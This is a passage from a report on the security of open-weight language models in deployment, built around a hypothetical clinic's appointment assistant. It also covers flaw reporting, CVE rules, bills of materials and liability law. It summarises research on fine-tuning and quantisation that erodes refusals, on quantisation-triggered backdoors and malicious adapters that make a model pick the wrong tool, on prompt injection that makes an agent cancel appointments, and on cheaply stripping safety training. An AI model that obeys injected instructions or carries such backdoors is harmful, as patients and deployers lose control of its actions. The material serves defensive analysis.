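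The clinic's combination of an adapter and a 4-bit model carries this risk too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained adapters on two models loaded in 4 bits. Harmful answers increased substantially with both models and both collections of human-written answers.

Agents show a similar pattern, though it is harder to interpret because fine-tuning can also make them more capable. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless web tasks. A Llama-3.1-8B agent then completed 61.9% of harmful tasks, up from 23.8%, and refused fewer of them. It also completed 22.4% of ordinary tasks, up from 2.4%. A Qwen agent completed four times as many harmful tasks as before even though it refused more of them, so at least part of the increase came from greater skill.

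Published models seem to lose less protection than these experiments suggest. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public versions of two small models with the originals. Safety scores fell by an average of 4.9 points for the Llama versions, or about 3 excluding the raw base model. The four Qwen versions showed no average loss. One of them, trained to call tools, scored 18 points higher on safety but also refused many more harmless requests.

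That safety score may be insensitive to lost protections, since a Llama version deliberately modified to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points. The sample also favoured well-documented models and included some made unsafe on purpose, so it can't show how often ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less safe.

### Refusals, injections and secure code

Most of these tests measure whether a model refuses a harmful request from its own user. Prompt injection is a bigger threat to the clinic. Developers don't train models to refuse to cancel appointments, so a model could still refuse everything it refused before fine-tuning or compression, yet cancel an appointment on a stranger's instructions.

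There is very little evidence on how fine-tuning affects resistance to prompt injection. *InjecAgent* (2024) tested tool-using agents and found that two fine-tuned agents resisted injection better than agents that had only received instructions in a prompt. Two agents are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that refuses less often is also easier to hijack. Han and Takahashi included 251 injection prompts but averaged the results with those from four sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

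A third protection is the model's tendency to write secure code, which refusal tests would not measure. A model may refuse to write malware and still write an insecure database query for a programmer who asked for a good one.

Which protections matter depends on the product. Resistance to prompt injection matters for any agent that reads outsiders' text, and secure code matters when a company runs what the model writes. Refusals matter most for a public chatbot, whose users are strangers who can embarrass the company. Refusals may also help an agent if an injected instruction is openly criminal, such as an order to write phishing e-mails. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that automated jailbreak searches succeeded more often against models fine-tuned on legal or cybersecurity data, while the models' general test scores stayed stable.

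### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation is that refusing depends on a small part of what the model computes. Guo and colleagues estimated how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. About 49% of the measured sensitivity lay along the single most sensitive direction in each part of the model, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals in part of the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions.

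A related explanation is that fine-tuning changes how answers begin. Before Hahm and colleagues trained their Llama agent, every refusal in the web test began with "I cannot". A model scores each candidate for the first word, and a candidate that scores d points higher than another is e<sup>d</sup> times as probable. Suppose a refusing opening scores 2 points more than an agreeing one, which makes it about 7 times as probable. If fine-tuning adds 3 points to the agreeing opening and leaves the refusing one's score unchanged, the agreeing opening becomes nearly 3 times as probable as the refusing one.

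Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Llama. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for agreeing grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead over agreeing that refusing had lost. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last layer's activity almost directly determines the first word. Copying it would restore most of the behaviour wherever the damage had started.

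Forcing the first words is a more convincing test. When the researchers made one fine-tuned Llama version begin every answer with a refusing phrase such as "I'm sorry", harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. In another version they fell from 85.7% to only 34.9%, so the opening is not the whole explanation. When Hahm and colleagues made their agent start with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task but also completed less than half as many ordinary ones as before.

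The training data also matters. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did much less damage than training it on people's answers to the same questions, which suggests that unfamiliar content or style causes much of the harm. Training a model to answer harmless questions it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful ones, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when this happens. The clinic's contractor could easily train a model this way by adding examples about medication. Selecting data carefully helps only partly. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety by one measure, and it still answered 52.7% of harmful requests.

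### What compression does to refusals

Quantisation can also change whether a model refuses a request, through rounding errors rather than new training examples. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and quantisation format, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while a standard quality score rose or barely fell.

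The worst case was a Llama model with a billion parameters, whose refusals fell by 68 points while its score for resembling reference answers rose by 8. Scores like this are averages over mostly harmless text, so losing refusals barely changes them. If one prompt in 1,000 calls for a refusal, a model that lost every refusal would score only 0.1 points lower. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that the compression methods also give refusals no special weight, since they try to reproduce the original model's calculations as closely as possible overall.

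The compression format made a large difference. Seven of the ten cases were among the 11 models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the model's weights. Refusals changed by less than 3 points in GGUF versions with 5 or more bits and in a widely used 4-bit GGUF type, though one of the six models in the 4-bit type failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks. The clinic's file is probably closest to this group, which is fairly reassuring, but Kadadekar did not test models with an adapter added.

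Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that Qwen3-4B answered 14.7% of harmful requests at full precision, 19.0% with simple 4-bit rounding and 11.0% with AWQ. AWQ may have made the model slightly safer, but with 300 requests, these are differences of 13 and 11 answers and could be chance. In a smaller Qwen model, simple 4-bit rounding raised the rate from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of the answers had become repetitive, and a judge that counts missing refusals can easily misclassify such output as compliance. For both reasons, these results don't support a ranking of compression formats.

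### What merging does

Merging combines the weights of several models. In the simplest version, each new weight is

w = λ × w<sub>1</sub> + (1 − λ) × w<sub>2</sub>,

where λ sets how much the first model contributes. If the first model has safety training and the second does not, a lower λ dilutes that training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two chat models with their own base models, the versions from before instruction training. Scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base models' level as λ decreased, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. The paper argues that such a blend is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can download anyway. That is a fair point about misuse, but it doesn't help a deployer who expected the chat model's protections.

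Merging can also make a model safer. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) notes that models specialised in one field are often much less safe than general ones. It combines the changes that made a general model safe with the changes that made another model an expert. In two fields, the merged model was as safe as the general model and lost little expertise. So a merged model is not necessarily less safe, but the contractor can't judge its safety from its name or general test scores.

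### Models that turn harmful only when compressed

An attacker can exploit rounding. With the scale of 0.01 from the earlier example, every weight between 0.025 and 0.035 becomes 3, so many different full-size models produce the same compressed one. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed that one of these full-size models can behave well while the compressed version does not. Their altered 3-billion-parameter StarCoder model wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests at full precision and 2.8% after 8-bit compression, though its general scores were similar in both forms. The full-size version was also more secure than the original model, which would make it attractive to a careful deployer. The drop in security came from a planted flaw, and ordinary compression has no such effect.

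The first version of the attack worked only on simple rounding methods. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended it to nine GGUF types, which choose their scales in a more complicated way. Across three models, the gap in insecure code between the full-size and compressed versions reached 88.7 points. An honest repackager could spread such a model by compressing a stranger's full-size weights and publishing the result. Compressing the model in-house protects the clinic against a dishonest repackager, but it would trigger this attack. The clinic would have to start from weights whose developer it trusts.

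An adapter from an untrusted source can compromise a model even when the model's own weights are trusted. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents adapters that behave normally on a full-precision model but cause wrong decisions of the attacker's choosing once someone compresses that model. One adapter makes the model select the wrong tool for a certain kind of request. The attacker doesn't need a secret trigger phrase or to know which compression method the deployer will use. The adapter's weights also look statistically similar to those of a harmless one, so scanners that inspect adapters may miss it. The clinic avoids this attack because its contractor trained the adapter.

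### Repairs and retesting

The most obvious way to restore lost refusals is to include examples of them in the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5's rate of very harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues got a better result by adding safety training after fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. General test scores mostly held steady, but they don't measure whether a model has also started to refuse harmless questions.

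Using an adapter instead of changing all the weights also helps preserve safety, at least with little data. Han and Takahashi calculate a small correction once from the original model and add it to any version made from it, without further training. The correction raised the Llama versions' safety scores by an average of 8.5 points, more than they had lost. They did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. Deployers can also repair safety as part of compression, as *Q-realign* (2026) and *Q-resafe* (2025) propose.

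All these methods mainly restore refusals. To protect the calendar, the contractor would do better to add training examples in which a letter contains hidden instructions and the answer ignores them. Developers have trained whole models this way, but it is uncertain how well it would work in a small adapter.

Whatever the repair, the contractor has to test the version that will run, with the same adapter, compression and chat template. Li and colleagues recommend giving the model the same inputs before and after compression and looking for new mistakes. This can reveal accidental damage, and also a planted change if the inputs include the kind of request the attacker chose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful injections from 5% to 10%, the contractor would need about 430 hostile e-mails for each version. At ten seconds per e-mail, testing both versions would take less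 than two and a half hours of computing time, though writing the e-mails would take longer.

The clinic should keep those e-mails to test each new adapter, because results from an old adapter do not carry over. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the models answered ranged from 73% to 82%.

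## Who finds, reports and fixes a flaw after release

The contractor can test the clinic's own version, but a researcher elsewhere may find a flaw first. Suppose that researcher discovers that a short, odd phrase makes the public model behind the clinic's assistant obey almost any instruction in an e-mail. Nobody planted this weakness. The researcher wants to warn everyone who runs the model but has no list of them.

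### Where the report goes

A researcher who finds a flaw in an open-weight model would most obviously report it to the original developer, but the developer may have no channel for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that addressed prompt injection, 71% accepted reports of it, but only 27% of those that addressed jailbreaks accepted reports of them. The same odd phrase might both jailbreak a model and hijack an agent through prompt injection, so the researcher would do better to report it as prompt injection.

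Telling other affected parties is mostly up to the researcher too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The paper's own system, also called FLARE-AI, can send one report to several developers, security agencies and flaw databases. It does not yet deal with flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so a report about the original model would not automatically reach the repackager or the clinic.

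Many people post the flaws they find in online discussions. Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier to collect 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub, and only 320 were linked to an official vulnerability number. Original models averaged 2.55 security reports each, and models derived from them averaged 1.69. Google's gemma-2b had 80 discussions of all kinds on Hugging Face, while one of its fine-tuned versions had three. A contractor who watches only the derived model's page could therefore miss most of the warnings.

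### Finding the copies

Anyone who wants to warn the users of derived models must first know which models those are. Hugging Face has a field for a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models on the hub have no parent listed. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or merging, are also empty.

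The weights themselves hold better evidence. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads numbers from the same positions in two models and compares the two lists, x and y, partly by their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The result is close to 1 if one model descends from the other and usually close to 0 if two teams trained them separately. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool had to read only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates and made no false matches.

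That is a small test, and the tool cannot recognise a model that learned from another model's answers without sharing its weights. Someone may also be able to disguise the weights to hide a model's origin, but most repackagers have no reason to do so. At about two minutes per model, checking all 2.9 million repositories would take one computer 11 years, or 1,000 computers about four days. That would be easier for Hugging Face than for a volunteer.

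*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) lists tracking inherited vulnerabilities as one use of model family trees. But a family tree built from the hub covers only what people have published there. A scan of the hub won't find the clinic's adapter, which exists on one back-office server.

### Exact repairs and approximate ones

The odd phrase contrasts with the llama.cpp bug in which a very large length became negative and passed a size check. A programmer can fix that bug for every possible input by correcting the number type, without affecting the rest of the program.

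The weights contain no line of code that makes the model obey the phrase. The developer could train the model on e-mails that include the phrase until it stops obeying, but this only makes obedience less likely. If a tester then sends 300 random variants and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because the 95% upper confidence limit after n trials with no successes is roughly 3/n. An attacker will also look for variants that the training missed. The training could also change unrelated behavior, such as how the model interprets "next Thursday".

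A few flaws in a model have an exact repair. Restoring the original text repairs an altered chat template, and restoring the original values repairs a handful of overwritten neurons if somebody has located the neurons and has those values.

Developers' discussions show the same difference. In a sample of 753 posts, Nguyen and colleagues counted 339 mentions of problems with outside tools and libraries and 289 mentions of solutions in that area. For model inputs and outputs, they counted 164 problems and 33 solutions. The gap is large, though the counts don't pair each problem with a solution.

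*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fix that is closer to a software patch. The method puts 50 trained vectors in front of the model's input, where they act like an instruction written in numbers. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the vectors contain 204,800 numbers (50 × 4,096), about 0.003% of the model's size. A vendor trains them on the answers of a safer model and sends them to customers as a small file. The patches brought toxic language, gender bias and harmful answers close to the safer model's level. The tests did not cover prompt injection, so it is uncertain how much such a patch would help the clinic. The clinic's server would also have to accept input in the form of numbers, and the memory flaw in vLLM was in a feature of this kind.

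Han and Takahashi's safety correction is an adapter, so a deployer can detach it if it causes trouble. Averaged over four measures, it recovered about 55% of the safety that the Llama versions had lost through fine-tuning and 36% for the Qwen versions. Some settings made the models refuse more harmless requests. Publishing such a correction is also risky because other people use the same technique in reverse to remove refusals.

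### Why nobody can update every copy

Even a perfect patch would reach the clinic only if somebody installed it, because a file of weights does not contact its developer.

An application that always fetches the latest version of a model gets repairs automatically, but it would also fetch a model that had been swapped in. Pinning the application to one version prevents this, but then it won't get repairs until somebody changes the setting.

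With a closed model, the provider can block the phrase for all customers the same afternoon and replace the model later. But customers have less control over the change. The new model may handle dates differently, the clinic's old test results no longer apply, and the clinic may not be able to go back. Some providers let customers stay on an older version for a while, which delays both the repair and the disruption. A company that hosts open-weight models can also update the model for all its customers at once, if a repaired version exists.

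In the meantime, the contractor could protect the clinic fairly well by blocking e-mails that contain the phrase and tightening the limits on the calendar tool. Both changes are quick to make once the contractor knows about the flaw.

### Whether flaws in the weights get a CVE number

People usually learn about software flaws through CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list of numbered flaws. Scanners compare the list with the software on a machine and warn of any match.

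The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, do not exclude flaws in weights. They forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from deciding whether to assign one based on the type of technology alone, and name AI as an example. A product altered to be malicious, for instance with a backdoor, may count as a vulnerability. A flaw should get a number whether or not a fix exists, and an organisation that can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign one.

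Other rules weigh against giving the model a number. Getting around a protection that is "inherently imperfect" should not normally count as a vulnerability, and a developer could argue that training a model to resist hostile text is such a protection. Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use somebody else's product. Each application that uses the underlying product insecurely gets its own number if there is a secure way to use it, and otherwise the underlying product gets a single number. Under this rule, the flaw involving the odd phrase belongs to the model only if nobody can build a safe assistant on it, and the limits on the calendar tool suggest that somebody can. But the clinic's assistant was never publicly available, and such products should not get numbers, so the flaw could go unlisted for both the model and the assistant.

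NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to model weights. On this view, a model that responds to hostile input is doing what it was trained to do, and the fault lies in the application that exposes it. A CVE number helps only if it identifies a separate, fixable weakness, and nearly every model is susceptible to some hostile input. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights.

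This argument is convincing for prompt injection in general, but less so for a specific phrase that reliably hijacks one family of models, since a deployer could look up the number, block the phrase or change models. The same is true of the political words that made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. It makes little difference to a deployer whether somebody planted such a flaw, so the exception for deliberate poisoning seems too narrow.

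The people who run the CVE list have not fully settled when AI flaws should get numbers. A survey by their AI working group gave mixed results, according to CVE Program (2025) minutes from January. By October the group had drafted guidance on the question, and CVE Board (2025) minutes record its view that most of the issues arise in applications. In a typical entry, which the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL reproduces, an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private discussion on the programming platform GitLab. The entry lists the versions that fix the flaw, but most weaknesses in weights have no equivalent upgrade.

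More entries would also mean more work for people who are already busy. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, participants said AI tools that find flaws had increased the workload at every stage, from checking reports to repairing the software.

### Bills of materials

A warning helps only a deployer who knows what the product contains. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components. If the clinic had one, the contractor's successor could search it for the flawed model instead of guessing what was on the server.

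In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for AI, with agencies from seven countries and the European Commission behind it. The entries fall into seven groups, which cover:

- the list itself, including its author and date
- the whole system and how data moves through it
- the models
- the datasets
- the infrastructure
- the security measures
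- the performance measures

For each model, the list should give the name, version, producer, licence and hash, and describe how the model was trained and which model it came from. It can name several producers for one model, such as the original developer and the people who fine-tuned it.

The record of which model a file came from matters most here. The clinic's 4-bit file has a different hash from the original, so searching for the original's hash would not find it. If the list also records that the file came from that model, the search succeeds. An honest repackager could supply this information in a few minutes. If the repackager left it out, the contractor would have to write "unknown" or investigate the weights.

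The G7 guidance is voluntary, but following it could help companies meet some duties under EU law, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The guidance adds to the general requirements for software, which CISA and agencies from many other countries updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), the updated requirements replace a US version from 2021 and now explicitly cover AI software.

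There seems to be no reliable count of AI products that come with a bill of materials. They may be uncommon, given the empty fields on Hugging Face and the finding by Ma and colleagues that nearly half of the applications they examined did not state which models they used. A bill of materials can also only trigger a warning if something in it matches an entry in a list of known flaws. If the odd phrase has no CVE number or similar identifier, even a complete inventory would show only that the clinic has the model, not that the model has a problem.

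### What European law requires

Three EU laws affect these products, and they apply from different dates. The table shows their status in December 2026, after the amendment to the AI Act that came into force in July.

| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Checking components, keeping a bill of materials, providing security updates | 11 December 2027 |
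| Product Liability Directive | Compensating people harmed by defective products, including software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act | Duties of those who supply general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act | Security of high-risk AI systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or, for AI in certain regulated products, 2 August 2028 |

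The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market.

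From December 2027, a manufacturer must also take care that third-party components, including free and open-source ones, do not make its product insecure. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains it. Its bill of materials must list at least the components that the product uses directly, though the manufacturer need not publish it. It must deal with vulnerabilities for the product's support period, normally at least five years.

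It is less certain how these rules apply to weights. The Act defines software as computer code, which fits the clinic's application better than a file of numbers. It also requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. Language models are known to be susceptible to prompt injection, so a strict reading would rule out most agents. Under a more workable reading, the whole product, including its limits on tools, would have to be reasonably secure.

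The Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to show that a defect in the product caused the damage. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An outsider's attack does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect helped cause the damage. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update that was within its control.

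A patient whose condition got worse because the assistant cancelled an urgent appointment could have a claim, but one who only had their details leaked would have to rely on data protection law. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence might work for a well-hidden backdoor but would be much weaker for a phrase that a researcher had already published.

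The AI Act exempts developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some of its duties. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* explains that they need not provide certain technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. For other models, the developer need not provide documentation that the clinic's contractor could have used.

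Someone who modifies a model can become its provider and take on duties for the modification. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original. Training takes roughly 6 calculations per parameter per token. If the clinic's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Training an adapter on 10 million tokens of letters takes about 4.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. The contractor would therefore not become a model provider, and hardly any repackager would.

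The Act's most relevant security rules, which require protection against poisoned data and hostile inputs, apply only to high-risk systems and are among those postponed. An assistant that moves appointments is probably not high-risk, but one that decided which emergency patients to see first would be.

### US law and the licence

The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the health privacy law HIPAA, a US clinic would still have to assess the risks to electronic patient data and have a written agreement with any contractor who handles it. Otherwise, responsibility depends mainly on contracts, state law and whether somebody was negligent. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing leading models do not apply to open-weight ones.

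Contracts give the clinic little recourse against the model's developer. Many open-weight models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which supplies the work "as is", without warranties, and excludes most liability. Other developers write their own licences. Cooley says companies that host a model themselves may also lack an indemnity, which is a supplier's promise to cover certain legal claims. A hosting company may offer one for a fee. These terms affect what the clinic can recover from its suppliers, but they do not bind a patient who never agreed to them. The EU directive also does not let a manufacturer use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person.

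### Who is responsible at the clinic

Suppose the clinic is in the EU, an attacker uses the odd phrase to cancel a week of appointments, and a patient is harmed. The clinic chose to let the assistant change its calendar, so it will have to answer to the patient under the ordinary rules for medical care and, if patients' details leaked, to the data protection authority.

The contractor is probably the manufacturer under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the new liability rules, because it built the assistant and supplied it commercially. But the older liability law, which is less clear about software, applies if the assistant was installed before 9 December 2026 and nobody substantially changes it later. If the clinic's staff had built the assistant only for the clinic's use, there might be no outside manufacturer.

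The repackager may be a volunteer known only by an account name. The original developer gave the weights away under a licence that disclaims liability, and can argue that the contractor should have limited what the calendar tool could do. An injured patient could probably recover more compensation, and sooner, from the clinic or the contractor than from the repackager or the developer.

None of these laws requires the original developer to fix the clinic's copy, and the contractor's duty is of little use if the contractor has gone out of business. The clinic can cover part of this gap in its contract by naming who receives security warnings, who may replace the model and for how many years. It should also keep the bill of materials and the test e-mails itself, so that another contractor could take over.

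## Whether deployers take precautions, and how misuse compares

The agencies' argument requires only that deployers who don't want a harm will usually take some precaution against it. A clinic that puts security duties into its contract has done more than that. Some researchers have started to check whether deployers take such precautions, and others have measured how well safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to remove them.

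### Flagged models in public code

The largest study of whether deployers take precautions comes from Adelaide University. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, published in October 2026, follows 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had publicly flagged. The flags cover code that may run when a model loads, unsafe operations while it runs, and backdoors built into its structure.

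The researchers searched GitHub for the exact names of these models and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 applications running on Hugging Face itself.

One example is a small model that classifies text as positive or negative in tone. It has more than 655,000 downloads and is flagged for a pickle file that could run code. The researchers found it in 449 repositories, including the automation tool Activepieces, and in 82 Hugging Face applications. Other people have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which have moved to safetensors, a file format that cannot carry code. Hugging Face had not scanned most of the 24, so their users would have seen no warning.

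To see how programs handle flagged models, the researchers examined 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 of the repositories. They traced the path from each model's name to the function that loads it, then used an algorithm to find recurring patterns. None of these patterns included a check of the model's origin, such as comparing a hash. Some programs did run checks before loading, but only for practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

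The researchers also looked for programs that loaded a model in a way that exposed them to the model's flaw. They found 533 places in code where programs were exposed to file-loading flaws. In 272, the loading function had no safeguard, and in 261, the programmer had left out or switched off an available one.

A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, since scanners often raise false alarms. Many of the repositories hold coursework or abandoned experiments rather than products. The flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated testing. The researchers did not run any of the programs.

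An algorithm that looks for common patterns will miss the origin checks of a few careful programmers, and it can't detect a hash that a contractor compares by hand. The 261 cases also include programs that don't mention PyTorch's `weights_only` setting. Recent versions of PyTorch turn the restricted loader on when the setting is left out, so some of those programs may now be safer even though nobody changed their code.

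The study also doesn't compare the flagged models with similar unflagged ones, so it can't show whether the warnings deterred anyone. It is good evidence that developers of public code don't routinely check a model's origin, but much weaker evidence of how many products are at risk.

### Requests and defaults

The spread of safetensors is a natural test of whether people adopt a precaution that someone else has prepared for them. Soon after releasing the format, Hugging Face built a tool that converts an old model and sends its owner a request to add the new file, which the owner only has to approve. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) examined 43,596 of these requests in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. Owners had accepted 13.9%, and 83.5% were still open.

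Owners who ignored a conversion request were not always careless. Anyone can ask the tool to convert someone else's model, and some owners reported that the converted file crashed or gave worse results. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack the conversion service. Many requests probably went to accounts that nobody maintains any more.

The tool still accounted for most of the early adoption of safetensors. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors but still active in 2024. Of the updates that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from accepting one of the tool's requests. Nearly all the owners who accepted one kept the old file beside the new one, so programs can still load the old file.

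Later counts show a large shift, although they measure different things. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that 59% of 22,834 model files were in unsafe formats, which include more than pickle. Pickle files have since become uncommon in new popular repositories, but older models that use them are still downloaded. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with only pickle files had over 400 million downloads a month and made up 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

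So the improvement came mostly from new models. The most likely reason is that Hugging Face's Transformers library began saving models as safetensors by default in November 2023. Most of the safetensors files that owners added without the conversion tool date from after that month. Safetensors also loads faster, and one developer in the discussions that Casey and colleagues read gave speed, not security, as the main reason to use it.

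A default is less likely to last when it gets in people's way. Kellas and colleagues report that some library maintainers switched off PyTorch's restricted loader because of pressure from users. Both the maintainers and the users who complained were willing deployers in CISA's sense.

### What developers check

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. The table shows how respondents verify the base model they work with; they could give more than one answer.

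| Method | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and descriptions on the hub | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic papers | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| Reputation of the organisation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

The most popular method relies on the publisher's own description of the model. An impostor can copy that description in seconds, and an honest publisher may leave things out. Nearly two-thirds of publishers said that lack of time often or always kept them from documenting a model fully.

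When asked for their three biggest concerns, 42.1% of users chose performance below what the publisher claimed, while only 18.9% chose security flaws in the weights or code. When users learn of a flaw in a model, they mostly test how their own application behaves and seldom trace which components came from that model. Such testing would reveal biased answers but would probably miss a backdoor.

Only about 5% of the 1,838 invited users replied, and they presumably care more about the subject than those who didn't. The survey also covers individual developers, whereas a bank with a security department may check much more and a clinic with one contractor may check less.

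Scanning by the hub may make people less careful. In a smaller survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with security scanners. Some of that comfort is misplaced, because those scanners miss a lot.

### Why willing people do little

Some deployers don't know that there is anything to check. If a model arrives inside other software, or its page shows no warning, nothing prompts a clinic using it to think about the model's file format.

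Even when deployers know about the risk, it makes little sense for each of them to check the same model separately. Hugging Face's scanner marked a popular model from the flair language library as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues established that it was harmless, but they had to read the model's loading instructions and then the library's source code. The model has over a million downloads. If the check takes four hours and 1,000 companies each do it, they spend 4,000 hours on a question that one published review could settle in four. No single company has much reason to write that review for the others, so most will load the model without checking it or pick another one.

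A deployer who knows about a risk and can afford the precaution may not be the one who loses money. In a 2006 article on the economics of information security, Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses. Their best-known example is cash machine fraud. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show the customer was cheating, while British banks could often blame the customer. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who could dismiss complaints became careless.

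A company that sells appointment assistants to hundreds of clinics is in a similar position to the British banks, because the clinics and their patients suffer most of the damage.

Anderson and Moore also discuss what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose one supplier spends a week checking its model's origin and testing it with hostile e-mails, and charges $3,000 more than a competitor who does neither. The clinic can see only that both assistants book appointments equally well, so it buys the cheaper one. The careful supplier then has to cut back on these checks or leave the market, although nobody wanted insecure products.

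### Removing safeguards on purpose

A deployer who wants to misuse a model has a simpler task. The 2023 *BadLlama* experiment removed a model's safety training for less than $200. Developers and researchers have since tried many ways of making safety training harder to remove, with little success.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, trying up to 40 settings for each attack. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

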